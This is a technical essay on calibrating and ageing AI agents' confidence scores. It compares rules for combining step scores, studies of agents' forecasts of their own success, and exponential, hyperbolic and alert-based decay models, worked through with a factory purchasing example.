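Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum, known as the weakest-link rule, as part of a framework that also gives evidence an expiry date. They are mainly concerned that a language model can produce any number of weak arguments. Averaging lets strong evidence hide a weak premise, and some other ways of combining evidence let ten vague observations add up to apparent certainty. Under the weakest-link rule, extra material cannot raise the score above that of the worst premise. The rule also shows the team what to fix. Replacing the blog post's forecast with a proper load test raises the score to 0.90.

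They also have a mathematical reason. Counting the same piece of evidence twice should not change the result, so combining x with x should give x. Suppose, too, that raising one score never lowers the result and that combining a score with 1 leaves it unchanged. Write ∗ for the rule and take x to be the smaller of two scores x and y. Then

x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x

so the result must be x, the minimum. The product fails this test, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81.

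The argument is sound for duplicates, because two copies of one speed test are right or wrong together and the minimum is then the exact probability. But a speed test and a traffic forecast can fail separately, so each extra premise that must hold can make the decision less reliable. For a chain of premises, the minimum is the highest probability that the scores allow, and it is exact only in the most favourable case. Gilda and Gilda nonetheless describe the rule as conservative and call the decision "exactly as reliable as its weakest premise". If a plan rests on 20 independent premises, each with a score of 0.95, the chance that all of them hold is 0.36, but the minimum is 0.95, so the plan would pass a confidence floor of 0.9.

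Gilda and Gilda discuss the objection that the rule is too strict because it ignores corroboration. Three independent studies supporting the same conclusion should give more confidence than one, but if each has a score of 0.8, the minimum is still 0.8. Suppose each study answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 0.985. Gilda and Gilda accept the objection and call the strictness a deliberate trade-off. They suggest that future software should detect whether pieces of evidence form a chain or support a conclusion separately, and choose the rule accordingly.

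How to combine confidence scores depends on whether the claims must all be true or the sources support the same claim. An order is right only if its price and quantity are both right, so adding a second claim can only lower the order's score. A supplier's web page and a phone call to its warehouse can both support the claim that a part is in stock, so the second source can raise the score, unless the person who answers the phone is reading from the database behind the web page.

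The five claims behind the factory's order each have a score of 0.99, so the chance that all are right is between 0.95 and 0.99. The factory could use 0.95 without having to account for how the errors are linked. For 50 steps with the same score, the range is 0.50 to 0.99, which is too wide to be useful.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

The software can have a model estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed, instead of combining scores for the steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted the tasks. In separate runs, the same models then estimated the chance of success at different moments.

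Before an attempt, the forecasting model received the task and could read the existing code but not run or change it. During an attempt, it received the work done so far, and afterwards it received the finished change. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average forecasts.

| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After | After a search for bugs |
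|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished work, it predicted 77% success for attempts that succeeded 22% of the time. Newer models can be almost as far off on hard tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was on the open conjectures in geometric analysis.

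There is no sign that seeing the finished work helped the models tell good attempts from bad ones, although the extra information was expected to help. The AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

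In one task, for example, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecasting model estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to use the exact internal name of a setting without being able to look it up. After reading the finished code, which looked plausible, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of success fell during the attempts, but they fell almost equally whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. At each point, the average forecasts for the two groups were within 0.05 of each other. By the last check, the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. A rule that escalated whenever confidence dropped sharply would have sent a person attempts that would succeed as well as ones that would fail.

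Telling the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues compared. It lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount, and a correction based on recorded outcomes gave a far lower ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, the forecasts fell further on failed attempts than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real faults, though the difference could be chance.

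Asking several models may not protect a factory from one model's overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempts on whether a task would succeed, counting a forecast above 50% as a yes. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Their agreement was not independent corroboration, so it did not justify raising a confidence score.

### How length can pass for confidence

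A useful forecast made during a task should at least predict success better than the step count does. An agent that is still searching after 40 steps is likely to fail, whatever confidence it reports. Lin and colleagues asked an agent in ALFWorld at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and compared its answers with a simple statistical model that predicted success from the step number alone.

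| Model and score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, corrected | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | under 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The step number did better than the stated forecasts on all three measures for both models. After correction, the forecasts had a slightly lower ECE than the step number but remained worse on the other two measures. The step number is informative here because successful attempts finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

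An AUROC of 0.293 means Llama's forecasts tended to be higher for attempts that failed than for those that succeeded. Its forecasts rose as an attempt went on, while a growing share of the attempts still running were ones that would fail. Correcting the scores against recorded outcomes brought the ECE almost to zero but left the AUROC at chance, because the correction in effect gave every step the same score.

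The result does not hold for every task. Lin and colleagues also tested agents on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number ranked its attempts about as well as chance (an AUROC of 0.495). The model's forecasts ranked them better but were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248. An older Qwen model gave mixed results on the same questions. Stated confidence therefore did not consistently beat the baseline, and developers have to check whether it does on their own tasks.

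In all four combinations of model and task, the forecasts were too high late in an attempt. For Qwen3.5-9B, they were 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. An average over the whole attempt hides most of this error because the early and late errors partly cancel. The same model's confidence in its individual steps was too low throughout. A developer who raised the overall forecasts because the step scores were too low would have made the late forecasts worse.

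The number of steps in a task can also make a combined confidence score look better than it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) collected a confidence score at every step from several models and combined the scores in four ways, including multiplication. He then multiplied random numbers in place of the step scores and, as a separate comparison, replaced the combined score with 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.1 with his simplest prompt on simulated online shopping (WebShop), ALFWorld, and tasks on copies of real websites (REAL).

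| Score for the whole attempt | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the last step | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

On ALFWorld, the product of the agent's confidence scores predicted whether an attempt succeeded with an AUROC of 0.91, but the product of random numbers did just as well. Both products shrink with every step because the numbers are below 1, and long attempts mostly fail, so the agent's confidence added nothing to what the number of steps already predicted. On WebShop, the agent's scores did somewhat better than random numbers. On REAL, every method was close to chance.

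Matsnev describes the product in his formula as a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length, but his results fit a plain product. The random scores had an ECE of 0.565 on ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded in 57.5% of tasks, so they were probably close to zero on average. The geometric mean of many random numbers between 0 and 1 would instead be about 0.37.

No rule for combining the scores was best on all three benchmarks. Gilda and Gilda cite a finding that an agent's least confident step predicts failure better than any average, but in these tests the minimum was the best predictor only on REAL, where it was barely better than chance. For a purchasing agent, a score that measures the length of an attempt may be misleading. If the agent's longest attempts are those in which it checks three suppliers before ordering, the product of the step scores would be lowest for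 its most careful work.

### Learning from whole attempts

A rule for combining confidence over steps can be learned from recorded attempts instead of chosen by hand. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises each attempt in 48 numbers calculated from the model's token probabilities. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the attempt. A simple statistical model learns a weight for each number from attempts whose outcome is known, and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It can work with a few hundred attempts, whereas larger neural networks trained on the same data gave less stable results.

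On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this lowered ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. Correcting the last step's token probabilities with temperature scaling gave a fairly similar ECE of 0.139, but an AUROC of only 0.610. The extra information from the rest of the attempt therefore helped mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, ECE fell further, from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement in ECE must have come from learning that the agent was usually wrong.

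The first and last steps most often gave the strongest signals, but the useful signals differed between tasks, so weights learned on one task did not always work on another. Weights learned on simple factual questions worked on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070, slightly lower than with weights learned on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, the same weights gave an ECE of 0.304, three times the ECE with weights learned on GPQA.

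Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. It had a lower ECE than a version trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). A factory could start with the general weights and replace them with weights trained on its own records once it had enough, provided its model's supplier provides token probabilities.

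A further step is to train the agent itself on the final outcome. In the method that Hathidara tested, a small Qwen model attempts the same task several times and, at every step, states its confidence that the attempt will succeed. Each step is labelled with the outcome of its attempt, Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A stated confidence of c earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score.

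In ALFWorld, training cut ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Giving every step a score of 0.057 would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best version was only modestly better than this constant score and the worst was no better.

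In the first three steps, where length gives no clue to the outcome, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This figure combines two abilities, recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. Hathidara separated the two and found that the improvement was in recognising hard tasks. Training produced no detectable improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, except in the early steps of TextWorld, a set of text-based games.

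Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful to the factory. A score of this kind could be trained to flag orders from complicated pages, which often go wrong, so that the factory can send them to a person. It would be much less likely to flag the rare plain page that the agent had misread.

### Task length is not the age of evidence

Success also falls with the length of a task in a way that resembles decay over time, and the same word, half-life, has been attached to both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the idea of a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fitted these data well: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that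 the task contains. If its time horizon is H, it completes a task of length L with probability

0.5^(L/H)

An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail. This explanation follows the product rule, which assumes that failures are not repaired.

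The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since concluded that agents probably have no constant half-life, because their failure rate falls as a task goes on.

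The failure rate may only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce this pattern. Suppose half the tasks give an agent a 50% chance of failing in each hour and the other half a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of all attempts fail. The attempts that remain are mostly at the easier tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, although the failure rate has not changed for either kind of task. Running the same task many times keeps the difficulty fixed and can show whether the rate really falls.

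Whichever account is right, this half-life is measured in human working time, not calendar days. An agent may do eight hours of human work in 20 minutes, and a price it read at the start hardly ages in that time. The factory's order, by contrast, would take a person ten minutes to fill in, but it then waits several days for the rest of the batch. In Ord's model, the wait adds no risk because it adds no work, yet the supplier's terms have a 1% chance of lapsing on each of those days.

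## How confidence should fall as evidence ages

The agent's calibrated confidence of 0.99 applies to the day it read the supplier's page. The software needs the probability that the terms still hold when the order goes out. That depends on how such terms change, so a decay formula has to start from a model of how they change.

### A fact that lapses at a constant rate

Suppose the terms lapse at a constant rate r and never come back. In a short time dt, a share r × dt of the claims that are still true become false, so dp/dt = −rp. The solution is

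p(t) = p(0) × exp(−rt)

With a starting confidence of 0.99 and a change rate of 0.01 a day, confidence is 0.98 after one day, 0.92 after seven and 0.73 after thirty. The half-life is ln 2 divided by the change rate, or 69 days.

The first factor, p(0), is the chance that the agent read the page correctly, and the second is the chance that the terms have not changed since. After thirty days, nearly all the doubt comes from the second factor, so a model that never misread a page would raise the score only from 0.73 to 0.74.

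Because the rate doesn't depend on how long the terms have been in place, the software needs only the time since the agent read the page.

The same curve appears in research on search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina give a copy a freshness of 1 while it matches the live page and 0 once it doesn't. If a page changes at random moments at an average rate λ, a copy of age t has an expected freshness of exp(−λt). A copy starts at 1 because downloading a page leaves no room for misreading it. In their derivation, the page's first change makes the copy outdated until the search engine fetches the page again.

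Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the model by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential pattern. But daily downloads can't show how many times a page changed in one day, and four months is too short to test the model on pages that rarely change. They also acknowledge that pages updated at regular intervals may not fit the model.

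A page's change rate may overstate how often a particular claim on it changes. For example, a supplier might correct a typing error on the page without changing the terms. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* that there is no single definition of a change, because what counts as one depends on what the copy is for. The factory should therefore count only changes to the terms.

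### When the fact can come back

Some facts lapse and later become true again. A part sells out and the supplier restocks it, or a discount ends and returns the next month. Let m be the rate at which a lapsed fact returns. True claims now become false at rate r while false ones become true at rate m, so dp/dt = −rp + m(1 − p). The two flows balance when p equals

b = m/(r + m)

which is the share of time for which the fact holds in the long run, or its base rate. Confidence approaches it by

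p(t) = b + (p(0) − b) × exp(−(r + m)t)

In a variant of the purchasing example, the supplier reinstates lapsed terms at a rate of 0.04 a day. The terms then hold for an average of 100 days at a time and are absent for an average of 25, so the base rate is 100/125, or 0.80. The last column of the table starts from the opposite reading, in which the page indicates that the terms had probably already lapsed.

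| Days since the reading | Terms cannot return | Terms can return | Terms can return, but had probably lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 365 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After 90 days, it hardly matters which page the agent saw, so the software should assign the confidence it would have given such terms without looking. Ageing evidence should therefore move confidence towards the base rate, and the score of an old "probably false" judgement should rise. Confidence should fall to zero only when m is zero, in which case b is also zero and the second formula becomes the first.

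The possibility of return keeps the score higher but makes the observation lose its value sooner. The gap between the score and the base rate halves every ln 2/(r + m) days, which is 14 days here.

Decay towards zero can also produce contradictory scores. Suppose the software stores "available" at 0.10 and "not available" at 0.90, and multiplies both by exp(−0.3) after thirty days. The scores become 0.07 and 0.67, which no longer add up to 1, although one of the two claims must be true. The score for "available" has also fallen without any new information, when the chance that the terms are back has risen to 0.64.

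*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives two end points for confidence in decisions about AI systems, such as whether to keep one running. It first states that, without new evidence, confidence tends to the value it would have with no evidence at all. It then illustrates the decline with an exponential that goes to zero, which it calls "illustrative rather than derived". The two end points are the same only if confidence with no evidence is zero. That may be reasonable there, because the paper defines confidence as how well the evidence supports a decision, and explicitly not as a probability about the world. The score on the factory's order is a probability, so it should tend to the base rate.

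The base rate depends on how the agent words the claim. "The part is in stock" may be true on 95% of days at a well-run supplier. "The price is 41.20 euros" has a base rate near zero, because a price can change to many other values and seldom returns to the same one.

Robotics researchers face the same choice when a robot maps a building and has to guess whether objects are still where it saw them. The usual tool, the persistence filter, combines noisy sightings with an assumption about how long objects stay, and treats a vanished object as gone for good. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) adds a second filter for reappearance and switches between the two. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) describes a later version that gradually discounts old sightings when no new ones arrive, until the estimate depends only on its prior assumptions.

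### Changes that do not come at a constant rate

For facts that change in other ways, a survival function S(t) replaces the factor exp(−rt) and gives the probability that the fact lasts longer than t. *PreSIST* (2026), a paper on predicting how long objects stay in place, splits a persistence filter into two parts. Observations set the level of belief, and the survival function controls how it falls until the next observation.

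If the fact was already *a* days old when the agent confirmed it, its chance of lasting another *t* days is S(*a* + *t*)/S(*a*). If facts change at a constant rate *r*, this ratio is exp(−*rt*) for every *a*. If the rate varies with the fact's age, the software needs the age of the fact as well as the age of the evidence.

If a supplier guarantees a quotation until 31 March, confidence in it stays at 0.99 until that date and then drops to zero. If the supplier can withdraw the quotation early, confidence falls slowly until the date and then drops. A half-life can't describe either curve.

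When a supplier updates its prices quarterly, confidence in an old price should fall in steps. At a rate of 0.01 a day, about 59% of prices would change over a 90-day quarter. Suppose the supplier makes all those changes on the first day of the quarter. A price that the agent read on 25 March then has a confidence of 0.40 on 4 April, while one that it read on 5 April still has 0.99 on 15 April. Both are ten days old, so the constant-rate formula gives both 0.90, which is far too high for the first and too low for the second.

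Changes also follow the working week. Brewington and Cybenko (*How dynamic is the web?*, 2000) monitored more than two million pages and found that most modifications fell within US working hours, with fewer at weekends. They warn that the assumption of a constant rate doesn't hold over hours and days. If a supplier never changes its terms at weekends, confidence in a page the agent read on Friday evening should still be 0.99 on Monday morning, whereas the constant-rate formula gives 0.96. Over a month, the difference mostly averages out.

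The same paper allows a grace period, during which a change does not count against the copy. If a supplier honours its old terms for two days after changing them, the factory's confidence stays at 0.99 for the first two days before falling, and after thirty days it is 0.75 instead of 0.73.

When something changes on a regular cycle, confidence can rise as well as fall. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues give the example of an office door that is open on weekdays and closed at weekends. If a robot sees the door open on Friday, its belief that the door is open should be low on Sunday and high again on Monday, because the base rate depends on the day.

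Other facts become more stable with age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, measured how long facts lasted before a different value replaced them, and fitted

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 gives a constant rate. Below 1, a fact is less likely to change the longer it has stood, and above 1, more likely.

The facts came from revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles and from 1,163 simulated patient records. Karhade grouped them by how often they came up and how much they changed. All six Wikipedia groups with a fitted curve had a κ between 0.17 and 0.35, and nine of the ten clinical groups were also below 1. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, at 1.48, because courses of treatment follow a fixed schedule and then end.

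The effect can be large. For facts in the opening sentences of articles, κ was 0.353 and τ was 181 days. On that curve, a new fact has a 59% chance of lasting thirty days, while one that has already lasted a year has a 96% chance of lasting another thirty days.

These results don't show that individual facts become less likely to change as they age. The patients came from a simulator, so their patterns partly reflect its rules. More importantly, a group that mixes fast-changing and slow-changing facts produces a κ below 1 even if every fact has a constant rate, just as mixing easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall. The falling rate still applies when forecasting a fact of unknown type, because a fact that has lasted a year is probably one of the slow-changing ones.

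### When the change rate is uncertain

The factory has the same problem with a single supplier if it doesn't know how often that supplier changes its terms. The rate of 0.01 a day may be only an average over suppliers, some of which change their terms every week and others once in several years. The right score is then the average of the exponential curves for the possible rates, weighted by how likely each rate is.

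Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied this average for future rewards that may never arrive. If the rate has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of exp(−rt) is exactly

1/(1 + kt)

This curve is a hyperbola and falls more slowly than an exponential with the same average rate. The table uses a starting confidence of 0.99 and terms that can't return.

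| Days since the reading | Rate known to be 0.01 | Rate uncertain, with a mean of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 365 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the first week the uncertainty makes almost no difference, but after a year the curve that includes it is about eight times as high as the curve that doesn't. That curve also has no fixed half-life. The score takes 100 days to halve and another 200 to halve again. A half-life fitted to evidence a few weeks old will therefore discount year-old evidence too heavily.

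Rechecking a fact gives information about how fast it changes as well as its current state. Nguyen Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, use this to help a robot learn which objects move. In their example, two mugs start with the same expected stay of two days, but one stays where it is and the other moves every second day. A filter with a fixed rate of change keeps making the same forecast for both, whereas theirs learns to predict that the first mug will stay and the second will move. In 116 of 120 simulated test sequences, its probabilities fitted the outcomes better than the fixed-rate filter's.

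Their method describes the chance of surviving one day with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work like counts of days survived and of changes. The mean is a/(a + b). If the factory starts with a = 99 and b = 1, the chance of surviving a day is 0.99. With b = 1, the expected chance of surviving the next thirty days is a/(a + 30), or 0.77. If daily checks then find the terms unchanged for 100 days, a rises to 199, and the chance of surviving a further thirty days rises to 0.87. Without the checks, a stays at 99, because days when nobody looked are not evidence that the terms are stable.

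### Objections to decay by age

Confidence should fall with age when a claim is about the present, but not when it is about a fixed date in the past. If the agent read the supplier's page correctly on 1 March, the claim "The supplier offered these terms on 1 March" keeps its 0.99 indefinitely. But "The supplier offers these terms today" refers to a later day each time it is used, so the 1 March reading supports it less and less directly. Karhade's system measures a record's age up to the date in the question, so a question about a patient's treatment in 2023 does not penalise a record from 2023 for being old now.

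Elapsed time should lower confidence only because the fact may have changed in the meantime. If a warehouse closes for two weeks and nothing enters or leaves, a stock count from the day it closed is still as reliable when it reopens. In that case t, the elapsed time in the decay formula, should count only the days the warehouse is open.

For a timeless claim, such as a proved theorem, r is zero because the claim can't stop being true, so confidence stays at p(0). That starting value can still be below 1 if the proof may contain a mistake. If someone finds a mistake, confidence should drop at once, however old the proof is.

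Karhade gives the example of a cancer patient whose record contains a gene mutation found in 2021 and a scan finding from 2023 that no longer holds because the disease has progressed. A single decay rate lowers the mutation's score more than the scan's because the mutation was recorded earlier, even though it is still true and important for treatment. In a test on simulated facts, Karhade measured how well a system ranked current facts above others, with higher scores being better. The system scored 0.274 with no allowance for age and 0.015 with a single decay rate. With rates learned for each kind of fact, each context and each individual subject, it scored 0.260, which recovered nearly all the loss but was still no better than ignoring age. The test measured only ranking, so it doesn't show how accurate the decayed scores would be as probabilities.

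A claim that changes slowly needs a small but nonzero r, even if it seems timeless. For example, "This seal fits that pump" may stop being true if the manufacturer redesigns the pump and keeps its name.

The last objection is that hearing nothing can be evidence that nothing has changed. If the supplier sends an alert whenever its terms change, and no alert has come for thirty days, the terms have probably not changed. The constant-rate formula assumes that the agent has no new information about whether the terms have changed, and that assumption doesn't hold when there is an alert system.

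Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive the correction for web pages. Recall is the share of changes that trigger an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that follow a real change. With the agent's starting confidence added, and n alerts since the last reading, their formula becomes

p(t) = p(0) × exp(−(1 − recall) × rt) × (1 − precision)ⁿ

Until an alert arrives, the score falls only to reflect the chance of a change that the alerts would miss. If the alerts have perfect recall, the score does not fall during that time, however old the reading is. Each alert multiplies the score by the chance that the alert is false.

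Real alerts are often much worse than that. For one public collection of web pages, Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that signals from sitemaps, the files in which websites list their pages and updates, had recall below 0.5 and precision below 0.2. With a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.2, thirty days without an alert would leave the factory's confidence at 0.85, compared with 0.73 with no alert system. A single alert would lower it to 0.68.

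The absence of alerts is also evidence only if the alert system is working. Suppose the system sends an alert for every change and never sends a false one, but there is a 5% chance that its connection failed just after the agent read the page. After thirty days without an alert, confidence should be 0.97 instead of 0.99. If the software detects that the connection failed, the lack of alerts provides no information, and the score returns to 0.73.

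## Decay rules in agent systems and how their rates are set

Every decay formula needs a change rate, or an equivalent half-life or expiry date. Several published agent systems preset these numbers. A half-life may estimate how quickly facts change, but in some systems it only controls which memories the agent retrieves first.

### A half-life of 30 days

Springdrift, the agent system that Brady describes, calculates the confidence of a fact that is t days old as

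c × 2^(−t/30)

where c is the confidence at the time of recording and 30 days is the default half-life. The software makes this calculation each time it reads the fact and leaves the stored record alone. If the operator later finds that some facts change more slowly, a longer half-life will correct the scores of old records as well as new ones.

If the score is a probability, a half-life of 30 days means facts lapse at a rate of (ln 2)/30, or about 0.023 a day, and last 43 days on average. The supplier's terms in the purchasing example lapse at 0.01 a day and last 100 days on average.

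| Days since the reading | No decay | Half-life of 30 days | Change rate of 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

After thirty days, the default scores the claim at 0.495, but the probability that the terms still hold is 0.73. For roughly the first 23 days, a score that never decayed would be closer to the true probability than the default. For a stock count, the default decays too slowly. If the count changes once a day on average and doesn't return to its old value, the probability that it is still right after one day is 0.36, but the default gives it 0.97.

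SmartVector, Xu's system for scoring stored documents, also uses 30 days by default. Xu models the decline on psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which describes how people forget memorised material over time. But stored prices become wrong when suppliers change them, and how often that happens has nothing to do with human memory.

Brady reports a single 23-day deployment with one operator. No fact recorded in that time could reach the 30-day half-life, so the trial couldn't show whether 30 days was a good choice.

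Decay can also affect which of two values Springdrift keeps. When two facts share a key, such as the price of a part, a housekeeping routine keeps the one with the higher confidence. Suppose the agent records a price with a confidence of 0.99, and twenty days later reads a different price from a poor scan with a confidence of 0.60. By then, confidence in the old price has decayed to 0.62, so the routine keeps it, even though the new reading is evidence that the price has changed. If the routine compares the original scores instead, it keeps the old price no matter how long ago the agent read it.

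### Points for feedback and use

SmartVector starts from the source's score, halves it every 30 days, and then adds and subtracts points:

decayed score + 0.03 × positive ratings − 0.08 × corrections + 0.01 × log(1 + retrievals)

Limits keep the result between 0.01 and 1. Xu made a correction count for more than a positive rating because users often accept an answer without checking it. This reason is sensible, but the points are not equivalent to changes in a probability.

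Suppose a buyer reports that a price in the official database is wrong. If the record is fresh, its score falls from 0.95 to 0.87, and it takes twelve such reports to bring it down to the minimum. If the buyer is reliable, one report should bring the probability that the price is right close to zero. Xu says the score changes approximate a standard Bayesian update that counts successes and failures. That update suits a source that answers many different questions, where each piece of feedback is another trial. But a single price is either right or wrong, so repeated reports about it are not separate trials.

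The ratings also never age, because the formula adds them after the decay. If users gave a record 20 positive ratings in its first month, it still has a score of 0.60 after 300 days, even though the decayed part has fallen to 0.001. A user who has just compared the price with the supplier's page provides much better evidence than those old ratings. After such a check, it is natural to restart the record's age at zero, since the agent has a fresh reading.

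The points for retrieval are small, and the logarithm keeps them from growing quickly. A thousand retrievals add about 0.07. That hardly matters for a fresh record, but it more than doubles the score of a 120-day-old database record, from 0.06 to 0.13. Frequent retrieval can also justify less confidence. The factory's agent may look up a part often because the factory orders a lot of it, and heavy ordering could make the stock count change faster.

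*Evidence Confidence Decay Model* (2026), from the company Phatfella, proposes a similar rule but gives no numerical decay rates or tests. Its rule multiplies a source's trust score by an exponential decay, adds or subtracts points for events such as citations and retractions, and multiplies the result by a separate freshness score. Evidence from academic and regulatory sources decays slowly, while news, financial data and sensor readings decay quickly.

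Setting a decay rate for each type of source is better than using one rate for everything, but a single source can contain different kinds of facts. A supplier's page may list a part's dimensions, which rarely change, next to its price, which changes more often. A system that scores freshness separately from confidence may also count the same age twice. In Xu's ranking formula, one component halves every 30 days, and the confidence score, another component, includes the same halving.

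Phatfella's rule also sets a minimum evidence score of 0.05, which is separate from the minimum confidence required for an action. Evidence that falls below 0.05 is supposed to drop out of new reasoning. But the formula raises any lower result to 0.05, so taken literally, no evidence ever drops out. The software would have to compare the score with 0.05 before applying the minimum.

### Expiry dates

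Gilda and Gilda use an expiry date instead of a gradual decline. Evidence keeps its full score until that date and then gets 0.1, whatever the score was before. The team receives an alert to check the evidence again, extend the date with a written reason, or retire the decision that depends on it.

The reset can raise a score as well as lower it. A claim that a test scored at 0.05 rises to 0.1 when the test expires. Gilda and Gilda argue that an old negative result is no more trustworthy than an old positive one, so 0.1 stands for "we no longer know". As a probability, however, 0.1 means the claim is very likely false. If the team doesn't know, the score should return to the base rate, which was 0.80 for terms that the supplier often reinstates.

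The 0.1 works better as a warning flag. Under the weakest-link rule, every decision that rests on expired evidence drops to 0.1 or below and becomes easy to find. A separate "expired" label would do the same without erasing the original score.

In one example, a team chose a language model based on a benchmark result from June 2024. The result expired in January 2025, and the team ran a newer version of the benchmark. The model did 12% better than before, so the decision stood even though the evidence for it had gone stale.

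This difference matters for their audit of 62 design decisions in two of their own software projects, one with a single developer and the other with two. Gilda and Gilda set the evidence to expire after 60 days in one project and 45 days in the other. Within two months, evidence had expired for seven decisions in each project, or 14 of the 62 (23%).

The percentage depends on the windows Gilda and Gilda chose. Shorter windows would have produced more expired evidence from the same projects. They acknowledge this, and also that they don't know when any of the decisions became wrong. The audit therefore doesn't show that 23% of the decisions were bad.

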